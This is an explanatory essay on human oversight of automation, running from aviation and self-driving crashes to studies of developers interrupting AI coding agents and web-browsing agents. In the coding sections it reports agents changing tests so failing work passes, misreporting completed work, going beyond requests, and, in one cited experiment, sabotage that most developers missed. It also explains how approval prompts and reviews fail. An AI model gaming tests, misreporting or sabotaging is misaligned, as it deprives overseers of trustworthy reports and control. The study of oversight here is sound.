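At 500 feet, the aircraft's speed and height both looked nearly right. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive, because both values were passing through their targets on the way down. A pilot who glanced at the airspeed once could not tell whether it was steady at 137 knots or falling. Between 34 and 8 seconds before impact, the speed fell by 22 knots, so two glances five seconds apart would have shown a drop of about four knots. For a pilot with time for only one look, the idle thrust was a better cue, because an aircraft on the right path at the right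 speed needs more than idle power.

The crew also had a rule they could apply without diagnosing the problem. Asiana's procedures required approaches to be stable by 500 feet, and the NTSB concluded that the descent rate and idle thrust should have made the crew go around. Some wildland fire crews use similar agreed triggers. But a trigger based on readings works only if someone checks them, and neither pilot made the callout that might have prompted a check.

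The trainee had a personal reason to continue. He told investigators he thought he would fail the flight and be embarrassed if he let all four lights turn red. He raised the nose, which slows an aircraft further if the engines are idling. Instructors often have to choose between letting a trainee struggle and stepping in, and this one stepped in too late.

The pilots' recollections differ slightly from the recorded flight path. The instructor remembered three red lights at 500 feet, but the NTSB calculated that the lights would have shown the aircraft slightly high. He may have been remembering what he saw a few seconds later.

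The low-speed alert was also late for this kind of failure. Its designers intended it for cruise, when an aircraft has more height in which to recover. The instructor pushed the levers forward three or four seconds after it sounded, which is not especially slow, but by then the aircraft was too low and slow to recover. The NTSB proposed an alert that would account for height and engine response time as well as speed.

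Boeing blamed the crew, arguing that "numerous cues", both visual and tactile, had warned them, according to the aviation news service AIN (2014). Woods and Sarter would treat that argument with caution, because they observe that people who review such accidents typically say that all the necessary data were available. The cues existed, but the crew had little reason to keep checking a speed they thought the autothrottle was controlling. The NTSB named the crew's failures as the probable cause and listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's inadequate description of it as contributing factors. It also thought the trainee would probably have noticed the falling speed if he had had more practice flying by hand.

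### When help arrives at a bad time

Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe a more general problem with supervising automation, which is that it can add work when people are already busy. As trouble grows, they have more to monitor, more explanations to consider and more colleagues to inform, and the automation may need attention too. For example, an autopilot may save the crew effort during a quiet cruise and then need reprogramming just as they prepare to land.

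Explanations from the machine do not necessarily solve this. Woods and Patterson discuss expert systems, an older kind of AI program that diagnosed faults and then explained its conclusions. The explanation arrived all at once, after the program had finished, when the operators were already busy with the consequences of the fault. They had to stop watching the process to read the explanation and compare it with their other data. Many ignored the program. People who solve a problem together usually give their reasons as they go, so a colleague can object before the conclusion.

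Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, examined a proposal to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths, with air traffic controllers stepping in only for exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify overruling a pilot, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to separate the aircraft.

### When the car asks and when the driver decides

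The cue for a driver to take over depends on the type of automation. Some systems drive without constant supervision in certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits, usually with a sound and a message. The driver must then understand the road quickly enough to drive safely. With partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the driver must watch the road throughout. The system may give a warning, but the driver is responsible for noticing its mistakes even without one.

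A test of how fast drivers respond to an alarm therefore shows little about whether they would have noticed the problem without one.

Drivers also step in when nothing has malfunctioned. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a car that parks itself. If small children approach, the driver can interrupt the parking until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the watered ground around a tree, she may prefer to take over and park it herself. In both cases, she can believe the system is doing its designed task correctly and still intervene because she cares about something it does not take into account.

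In a 2023 study of takeovers on the road, Sina Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Drivers disengaged the systems when they saw unwanted behaviour, such as erratic steering or running a red light, but also when they only expected a failure. They distrusted the automation in bad weather and on unusual roads. Some switched it off when a passenger was uncomfortable or another driver was angry.

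The cues differ most in how much time they leave:

| Cue | What the driver compares it with | Time it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Late braking | The point at which the driver would have braked | Often a second or two |
| Odd lane position | Lane markings and nearby vehicles | Usually a few seconds, less beside a lorry |
| A junction or road layout that has caused trouble before | Memory of earlier trips | Often a minute or more |
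| Heavy rain or roadworks | Beliefs about what the system can handle | Often minutes |
| A passenger's unease | The driver's own view of the road | Depends on what the passenger has seen |

Late braking gives a driver little time to take over because she can't recognise it until the car has passed the point where she would have braked. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second, about 108 kilometres an hour, towards a stationary queue. It needs 150 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 56 metres if it brakes hard, at 8. The car covers the 94-metre difference in just over three seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, she can wait only about 1.6 seconds past the point where she would have started to brake gently. Taking over at the first hint of lateness is safer, but many of those takeovers will be needless because the car would have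 braked a moment later.

Knowing where the system tends to fail is more useful than watching for visible signs of trouble, because the driver can act before any appear. But this knowledge can go out of date. A software update may fix the fault at one junction and introduce another elsewhere, and a driver who always takes over at the first junction won't find out that the car can now handle it.

Nordhoff's interviews, like those with fire officers, cannot show how often each cue comes before a real failure. Users of an experimental driving system are also likely to be more interested in its behaviour than ordinary drivers are.

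### The operator who was not looking

Every cue in the table, except perhaps the passenger's unease, requires the driver to be watching. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait a second before reacting to a sudden hazard, to reduce false alarms. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

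The operator was looking down until about a second before the car hit Herzberg. She said she had been monitoring the car's display, but investigators concluded that a television programme streaming on her phone had distracted her. They thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The cue, a person in the road, was about as clear as an overseer can get and took no experience to interpret.

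The investigators faulted Uber as well as the operator. They said the company had done too little to supervise its operators or to counter the tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and some months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or noticed that the operator was looking down.

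How long someone looks away at a time can matter more than the total time spent looking away. Suppose a hazard appears at a random moment and the driver must see it within three seconds to avoid a crash. A driver who repeatedly looks away for two seconds and back for four will always see it in time. One who looks away for ten seconds and back for twenty also spends a third of the journey looking away, but will see the hazard too late about 23% of the time (7/30), because any hazard that appears in the first seven seconds of a ten-second lapse goes unseen for more than three seconds.

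Conscientious people can also miss one problem because they are attending to another. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew was preoccupied with a burned-out landing-gear light. Olson cites the crew's failure to notice the plane's gradual descent as a possible case of cognitive tunnelling, in which people under heavy load concentrate on a few prominent cues.

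### Remote staff, and what a shared view provides

Some companies have removed the driver and rely on remote staff to help when a car asks. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sudden rise in requests had delayed some replies and contributed to congestion. This is the escalation that Woods and Patterson described. The power cut led many cars to ask for help at the same time, and a team large enough for an ordinary day could not answer them all promptly.

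The remote staff responded to requests from the cars, so how much they could help depended on whether the cars sent requests about the right things. If a car misjudges a situation without detecting any uncertainty, it may not send a request, and remote staff can't feel it brake late as someone in the car could.

A driver in the car has the advantage of feeling its motion. Harsh braking or a sudden swerve can alert a driver who is looking away, even if the software hasn't detected its own mistake. But people feel changes in motion much better than steady motion, which is one reason a gradual descent like the one over the Everglades can go unnoticed. Designers can also remove physical cues. Airbus's thrust levers stay still when the autothrottle changes the power, whereas Boeing's move, so pilots can feel the change by hand.

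The second advantage is that the driver can look through the windscreen at the same road the car is sensing. A driver, or even a passenger, can see that the car is heading for a parked lorry without understanding the software. This view does not depend on the software's interpretation, unlike the dashboard display, which may omit an object the software has failed to recognise.

A driver can feel the car move and see the road ahead, but a person overseeing an AI agent that edits files feels no movement and does not automatically see its changes.

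## Software developers: interrupting AI coding agents

A developer follows a coding agent mainly by reading its messages, the commands it runs and the files it edits, which appear in a window as it works. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the developer can stop the agent at any moment with the Escape key. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that file changes already completed stay in place. Stopping the agent cannot undo actions outside the computer either, such as sending an email, so a later interruption prevents less damage. The developer can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which receives it when its current commands finish.

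Coding agents log these interactions, so researchers can count interruptions across hundreds of thousands of sessions, whereas the main study of fire commanders covered 32 incidents. But the logs don't record what a user noticed. Suppose the developer in the opening example stops the agent just after the test file appears on the list. The log records the file name, the keypress and whatever she types next. Unless her next message explains why she stopped the agent, researchers can't tell from the log whether she reacted to the file name or never saw it and had remembered a requirement.

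Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, has published the largest studies. Researchers at Microsoft, which sells GitHub Copilot, did one of the main interview studies, mostly with Microsoft's own developers. University researchers have led several other studies, including two based on public logs.

### More freedom and more interruptions

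Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often new and experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it. It counts interruptions by turn, and a turn lasts from a user's request until the agent stops. In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, but users could switch to full auto-approval.

People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

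Anthropic thinks that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action beforehand. They may also have "more honed instincts for when their intervention is needed", which would make them resemble the experienced nurses and fire commanders. A simpler explanation is that users who no longer approve each step can't deal with a problem by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt.

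Some arithmetic shows how much the simpler explanation can account for. Suppose that experience changes nothing except how often people use auto-approval, and that shares of sessions can stand in for shares of turns. Let a be the percentage of turns that people interrupt when they approve each step, and b the percentage when they do not. Then

0.8a + 0.2b = 5 for new users

0.6a + 0.4b = 9 for experienced users

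which gives a = 1 and b = 21. The switch to auto-approval could therefore explain the whole rise, but only if people interrupted auto-approved turns 21 times as often as the others. If they interrupted them three times as often, the switch would raise the overall rate from 5% to about 6.4%, roughly a third of the rise that Anthropic found. Separate interruption rates for the two settings would show which figure is closer to the truth.

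*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, whether the agent wrote none, some or nearly all of the code that the developer finally saved. If giving the agent more freedom multiplied interruptions by 21, the rate would probably differ more in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code. But this evidence is indirect and weak, because a developer can let an agent write all the code and still approve each step.

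The rise may have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reached 750 sessions may also have interrupted often from the start. They were unusually heavy users, since everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025 and reaching 750 sessions by mid-February would have taken about five a day. Tracking the same users over time would separate the effect of experience from differences in who keeps using the tool.

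Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff were gaining experience, but the agent was also improving, so they may have had less to correct.

A rising interruption rate isn't enough to show that overseers have developed sharper instincts, because they may just have become impatient. Someone with sharper instincts would stop more of the runs that were going to fail and fewer of those that were going to succeed, while someone who was just less patient would stop more of both. Nobody knows how the interrupted runs would have ended, so the rate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

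The size of the change is also open to interpretation. Experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often as beginners, but that is only four more turns in every hundred. The news site The Decoder wrote of the same figures that they "don't intervene much more often".

### Why people stop an agent

Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, read a sample of 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons for them. The table lists the most common reasons, with notes in the last column on whether each one implies a fault.

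| Reason for the interruption | Share | Had the agent done something wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Perhaps, or the user had left something out |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Usually |
| The user had received enough help to carry on alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | No |
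| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |

At least 19% of interruptions therefore had nothing to do with a fault, much as surgeons sometimes take over only to demonstrate a technique. Using the interruption rate to measure how often agents go wrong would count these as failures.

The categories describe what people wanted to achieve by interrupting, not the cues that prompted them. A developer who stops an agent to correct it may have seen the mistake in a command, a file name or one of the agent's messages. Only the complaint that the agent was slow or hanging comes close to identifying a cue, because a person can measure how long the agent is taking.

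*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65% of developers), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). About a third had intervened because the agent was about to modify a file it should leave alone, and a similar share because of a risky command. These are shares of developers, so they cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's shares of interruptions.

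Airline pilots often missed problems like unrequested changes. Developers may notice these changes more easily, since many tools show every changed file in one list. But developers can only report the changes they noticed, so the survey does not show that they miss fewer than pilots do.

Sometimes the agent stops to ask a question, so the overseer doesn't have to notice that it needs input. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked much less often, in only about 3% of turns, which was fewer than users interrupted.

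The two studies had different users and may have counted different things as questions. In Anthropic's data, agents most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which a stricter study might not count as a question. Either way, a developer who waits to be asked depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty, as Waymo's remote staff do.

### Approving without looking

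Approval requests let an overseer refuse an action before it does harm, but people may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. This figure alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, since most commands are probably safe.

The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a practice environment. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. They may have been less careful than usual because the projects were not their own. Even so, the decline suggests that people become less likely to read requests as they see more harmless ones.

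An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. On these figures, having a person approve each action adds very little to the automated check. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells an agent that is more useful when people leave it running. In August 2026, it made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. New users no longer start by approving every action, so the difference between beginners and experienced users may now be smaller.

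Users look at plans much more critically than at permission requests, and reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the developer has thought about, whereas a permission request may show a single technical command without indicating what the agent will do next.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing of a security or privacy problem involving agents did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of one, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. The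 gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

### Watching, waiting and the clock

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The interviewees rarely watched an agent as it worked, preferring to plan the work with it beforehand and review the result afterwards. Most never made a point of reading the reasoning trace, the text an agent generates as it reasons.

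The researchers suggest that this was because the developers gave their agents small tasks, which finished quickly. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, so there was usually little to watch. Waiting until the end makes sense when a mistake wastes only a few minutes, but it wastes more work when an agent runs for an hour and builds later steps on an early mistake.

Other studies describe more active supervision. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes experienced developers who plan with their agents and supervise them closely, and more than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported watching the output. The findings may differ partly because people mean different things by watching. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects.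 Many alternated between monitoring the agent and waiting for it. One read for a while, did something else and then looked again, and explained that "when I read and something seems really off, I stop it". Another sometimes watched YouTube, but both could truthfully report in a survey that they watch the agent and intervene when needed.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed became suspicious of a running agent when the run took abnormally long or the conversation went on for too many turns. One said that after 30 minutes or an hour, the agent "starts doing random things".

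An overseer can use these cues without reading anything the agent has written. She only needs an expectation, such as that correcting a label should take about a minute. If the agent is still working after ten minutes, she has reason to check its work, even if its messages are confidently worded. The fire chief beneath the burning attic used time in a similar way.

A long conversation may also cause the trouble. An AI model works from the text of the session so far, which fills with old instructions, abandoned ideas and failed attempts. In online discussions that Park and colleagues studied, one developer described an agent that "starts building on its own previous assumptions" as it makes one fix after another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused.

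Hard tasks take longer and are more likely to fail, even if the length of the session does no harm. A developer who has seen many long sessions go wrong therefore cannot easily tell whether the length or the task was the cause. If she blames the length when the real problem is the task, she will start a new session and run into the same difficulty. An experiment could separate the two by giving agents the same task at the start of a fresh session and at the end of a long one.

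What counts as a long run also changes quickly. In late September 2025, one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A developer who still stopped runs at 25 minutes would by then have interrupted some that were long only because the task was ambitious. A rule such as "twice as long as this kind of task usually takes" would stay useful longer than a fixed limit. It would still miss an agent that goes wrong quickly, such as one that rewrites a test and reports success within two minutes.

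### Redirect the agent or start again?

A developer who notices a problem can tell the agent what is wrong and let it continue. Some of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that this did not work. One said that the agent "doesn't get back on track" even with the right information, so the interviewee had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and restart. Redirecting seems to take less effort than restarting, but whether it is the better choice also depends on r, the chance that stepping in prevents the loss.

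Suppose a failed task wastes 120 minutes. Redirecting the agent takes 5 minutes and works 30% of the time, while restarting takes 20 minutes and works 80% of the time. On average, redirecting alone loses 89 minutes (5 + 0.7 × 120) and restarting alone loses 44 (20 + 0.2 × 120). The best plan is to redirect once and restart if that fails, which reduces the average loss to about 36 minutes (5 + 0.7 × 44). But this works only if the developer can tell promptly that the redirection has failed. If the agent agrees with the correction and then drifts back to its old approach, redirecting first may no longer save her time.

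Restarting also clears the agent's earlier assumptions, so the new session can look at the problem afresh. The developer should still keep a note of what went wrong, or the new session may repeat the mistake.

The developers whom Park and colleagues observed stopped the agent and went back to planning when they found a fundamental problem during a run. When they found a smaller fault in finished work, they usually described it to the agent, but fixed it themselves if that was quicker or they expected more prompting to waste time.

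*ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a tool for tracking several agents at once. In a controlled study with 16 participants, people who used it completed more tasks and spent less effort keeping track. However, some users knew when an agent needed attention but not how to steer it, and some felt less familiar with the code because they no longer tracked the agents themselves.

### Four shortcuts for checking finished work

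Most corrections come after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Such pushback was roughly ten times as common as interrupting the agent. Most developers therefore have their best chance of noticing a problem when they review the work, but an agent can produce far more code than they have time to read.

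Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers use. The table describes them and suggests how each can mislead.

| Shortcut | What a developer might do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the plan as a description of the work | Read the plan and skip the steps in between | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Read the test results instead of the code | The tests may be incomplete, or the agent may have changed them |
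| Glance over the results | Compare a few changes with the agent's explanation | The explanation may itself be wrong, and bad code can look plausible |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accept its use of a programming library they have never used | They trust it most where they are least able to spot a mistake |

A developer who has agreed a detailed plan with the agent already knows what it is supposed to build, and can reasonably concentrate on the parts where it is likely to go wrong. But a plan is better evidence that the agent understood the request than that it carried it out. One developer told the researchers that what the agent did in between did not matter, which would be safe only if agents always followed their plans.

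Tests are more useful because they check the code itself. Suppose that 20% of an agent's solutions are wrong, and that the tests pass all the correct solutions and a quarter of the wrong ones. A solution that passes then has about a 6% chance of being wrong (5/85). If the agent can alter the tests and does so whenever they fail, every solution passes, and the chance that a passing solution is wrong returns to 20%. The developer sees the same green tick in both cases. She can guard against this by writing or approving the tests beforehand and checking that the agent has not changed them, which takes much less time than reading all the code.

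How much a developer can learn from glancing over an agent's work depends on what they compare it with. One developer said it was easy to see that the agent had done the right thing "based on what it said". Comparing the work with the agent's explanation can reveal an action that contradicts it, but if the agent has misunderstood the problem, its code and explanation may still match. Another developer estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons 10% of the time, and said they sounded confident anyway.

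To make up for their lack of knowledge, some developers gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed. As with the silent warships in the Exocet incident, the value of this check depends on whether the sources can go wrong independently. Two agents given the same vague request may make the same plausible guess. Rewording the request, or giving one agent the original problem and the other the finished code to criticise, might produce more useful disagreement.

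Participants also checked more when a mistake would have worse consequences. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. In the takeover rule, L is small for a prototype, so the developer can accept a much higher risk of failure.

Such shortcuts leave people vulnerable to an agent working against them. In the experiment *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by an AI agent during a task of about five hours. The researchers attribute this to minimal code review, a plausible cover story and too much trust in the agent.

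### What developers object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, using pushback from the developer as the sign that something had gone wrong. An AI model found 16,118 supported cases. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

The researchers sorted the failures into seven types. A case can belong to more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column lists what a developer would probably need to notice each type.

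| What the agent did | Share of cases | Example | What helps a developer notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | Remembering the instruction |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27% | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages | A clear idea of the intended result |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Reported a successful upload that had failed | Checking the actual result |
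| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Made the project's tests fail | Running or reading the code |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file | Knowledge of the system |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Changed code in response to a question | A list of changes |
| Ran a command wrongly | 3% | Used an incorrect file path | An error message |

Developers can notice many of these cues without reading code. They can see that a page scrolls when it should not, or remember telling the agent to leave something alone. Misreported work is harder to notice because the agent's message removes the usual reason to check. Developers find out only when they try the feature or look for the uploaded file.

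The cases also suggest a cue that is available before the agent starts, which is whether the previous session on the same project contained a visible failure. If it did, the next session had a 52% chance of containing one too, compared with 34% if it did not. Experts in other fields rarely have base rates like these. The difference may reflect a difficult project or a demanding developer rather than a fault that carries over, but either way it is a reason to check on the agent earlier than usual.

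Failures per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but cases where agents broke instructions or misreported their work made up a growing share of the remaining failures. A developer who checks only for faulty code therefore misses a growing share of failures. This does not necessarily mean that agents misreported their work more often, because other failures may have declined faster.

These figures cover only failures that a developer noticed and complained about to the agent. They omit cases where the developer quietly fixed the code, threw it away or never saw the fault. Some kinds of failure are probably undercounted more than others. A developer is likely to object when an agent ignores a direct order but may fix a small coding error without comment, and a subtle error may reach customers before anyone finds it.

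This makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Faulty code accounted for 23% of cases when developers used an agent inside a code editor, but only 8% when they used one from the command line, a text window where they type instructions. Agents on the command line may have written better code, but developers there may also have seen less of it, because an editor displays the code.

The evidence about how failures ended is similarly limited. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of cases. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91%, the developer took over in about 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. But these figures cannot show how often agents correct themselves, because the data usually exclude mistakes that an agent spotted before anyone complained. They probably also understate takeovers, because a developer who does the work herself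 need not tell the agent.

Developers were most likely to take over when the agent had gone beyond the request, doing so in 13% of resolved cases of that type. The researchers suggest that undoing unwanted work by hand is easier than explaining to the agent exactly what to reverse. If so, developers take over partly for convenience, and a high takeover rate does not mean a failure was especially serious.

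### Who recovers when a session goes wrong

Expertise seems to matter more after a problem has appeared. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A session counts as troubled if its log contains clear evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or complaints from the user. Novices reached verified success in 4% of their troubled sessions, compared with 15% for experts. Verified success means that an AI model found firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code, that the user had achieved the goal.

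Even the experts usually fell short of this standard, but about 80% of their troubled sessions were at least partly successful, compared with 60% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned between 5% and 7%. The figures allow for differences in the type and value of the work, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job.

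Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. Militello's study of neonatal nurses had a similar result. A working knowledge of the subject may be enough to recognise most problems, and further experience may add only a little.

Expertise here meant knowledge of the task rather than skill at programming. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a program must follow. The accountant could notice a wrong total without reading any code. In the opening example, someone who knew the correct sales tax could have found the fault by working out one invoice by hand, even though the altered test had passed.

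But part of the gap between novices and experts may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. Claude rated each user's expertise from the same transcript it used to judge the result, based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. Someone who catches a mistake is therefore more likely both to receive a high rating and to rescue the session. A fairer test would rate expertise only from the part of the session before the trouble began.

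The measure of success includes passing tests as firm evidence, so a session could count as a recovery even if the agent had weakened a test without the user noticing.

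## Web users: stepping in when an agent browses for them

A web-browsing agent clicks and types on pages its user can read. Someone who asks it for running shoes under $100 needs no training to notice that a pair costs $140.

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to do 20 web tasks each with CowPilot, a browser extension that runs an AI agent. Half the tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the rest. CowPilot highlights each action before taking it, and the user can let the agent proceed, pause it or take over. Across the 400 task records, the agent took 2,748 steps and people took 1,476.

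By those totals, people took 35% of the steps, but by the study's averages per task, they took only about 16% (1.6 of 8.7 steps in the shared tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 in the others). The records may also leave out some of the worst runs, because participants could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit.

### Why people stepped in

After each task, participants explained why they had stepped in. Some did so because the agent had done the wrong thing or acted too early, for example by choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for a product. Others saw it repeat an action that wasn't working. A second click may be reasonable if the page is slow, but a fourth rarely is, and users can easily notice the same click being repeated on a page that hasn't changed.

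The agent also ignored requirements, such as a price limit or the city in a request for a weather forecast. Users who remember their instruction can catch this if the page shows the mistake. For example, they can see that a $140 price is over the limit, but they can't tell from a list of shoes that the cheapest pair is missing.

Some users discovered what they wanted only by watching the agent. They asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised that the brand mattered when the agent followed the instruction but picked one they didn't want. Unlike the fire commanders, these users had no prior expectation for events to contradict.

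In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with professional designers, who watched an agent build web pages on a canvas they could also edit. Eight of the ten said watching made them more aware of how they wanted things done. Yet they avoided stepping in because the agent sometimes misread or reversed their edits. The researchers then built a version that kept track of the user's changes, and 12 designers who used it worked alongside the agent in about a third of their turns. A user who rarely steps in may therefore have noticed many problems but learned that stepping in does not work.

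CowPilot users also helped with page elements that the agent could not operate, such as drop-down menus and captchas, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Some stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong because they feared a mistake they could not undo, especially if an earlier attempt at the task had failed. This fits the takeover rule, since the earlier failure raises p and the lack of an undo raises L.

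Huq and colleagues do not give the share of interventions for each reason. CowPilot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so trouble with menus has probably become less common since then, but unstated preferences have not.

### Four measures of an intervention

The researchers describe each user's behaviour with four measures. In this invented record of a shoe purchase, A is a step by the agent and H a step by the human:

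A A A H H A A A A H

The user sets a price filter that the agent skipped (steps 4 and 5), lets it continue, and pays for the shoes herself (step 10).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Separate interventions divided by all steps | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Intensity | Human steps divided by agent steps | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average position of the human steps, where 1 is the end of the task | (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0)/3 = 0.63 |
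| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1/2 = 0.50 |

These measures can be misleading for a single task. The position of 0.63 falls in a stretch where the agent was working alone, and the handback rate counts the payment as a case where the user kept control, although there was nothing left to hand back. The researchers therefore pooled each person's tasks before sorting people into four styles.

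Hands-off users almost never stepped in. Takeover users stepped in rarely and usually late, then tended to finish the task themselves. Hands-on users stepped in often and did many of the steps, but regularly gave control back. Collaborative users made short corrections earlier in the task and consistently let the agent carry on, which suggests they saw its mistakes as local.

The grouping is tentative because the researchers set their algorithm to find four groups, and it would have found four in almost any data. With 20 people, the groups also average only five members. But half the tasks were identical for everyone, so the choice of task cannot explain all the differences. Some supervising surgeons likewise took over more often than others.

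### Predicting the next intervention

Huq and colleagues then trained AI models to predict whether a user would intervene at a given step. The models received the history of the task, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and answered either "ask the user" or "continue". The researchers trained them on 1,247 steps and tested them on another 251, including 37 where users had intervened.

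The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%, meaning percentage points. Gemma, an open model from Google, went from 23.9% to 85.3%. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Predictor | Interventions predicted, of 37 | False alarms, of 214 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "continue" | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
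| Gemma after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 64.1% |

A program that never requested user input would have been exactly as accurate as the trained model. Most of the gain came because Gemma requested input at nearly every step before training and seldom did afterwards. The trained model's 16 requests matched eight interventions and missed 29. It did learn something, since 16 requests placed at random would have matched only two or three.

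Gemini caught 13 more interventions than trained Gemma but also raised 66 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice if missing an intervention is more than about five times as bad as asking a needless question (66/13).

The researchers also built a predictor into a browser agent, PlowPilot, which asks for help only when the user seems likely to step in. Sixteen people rated it on six questions, such as whether they felt in control and whether it saved them time. Their ratings averaged 36.8% better than those the original participants had given CowPilot, which the researchers describe as a rise in usefulness. But 12 of the 16 had never used CowPilot. The other four were the only original participants to return, and they may have liked the agent more than those who did not return. People may also prefer fewer interruptions even when the agent fails to ask at a moment that matters.

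### When users step in and when they should

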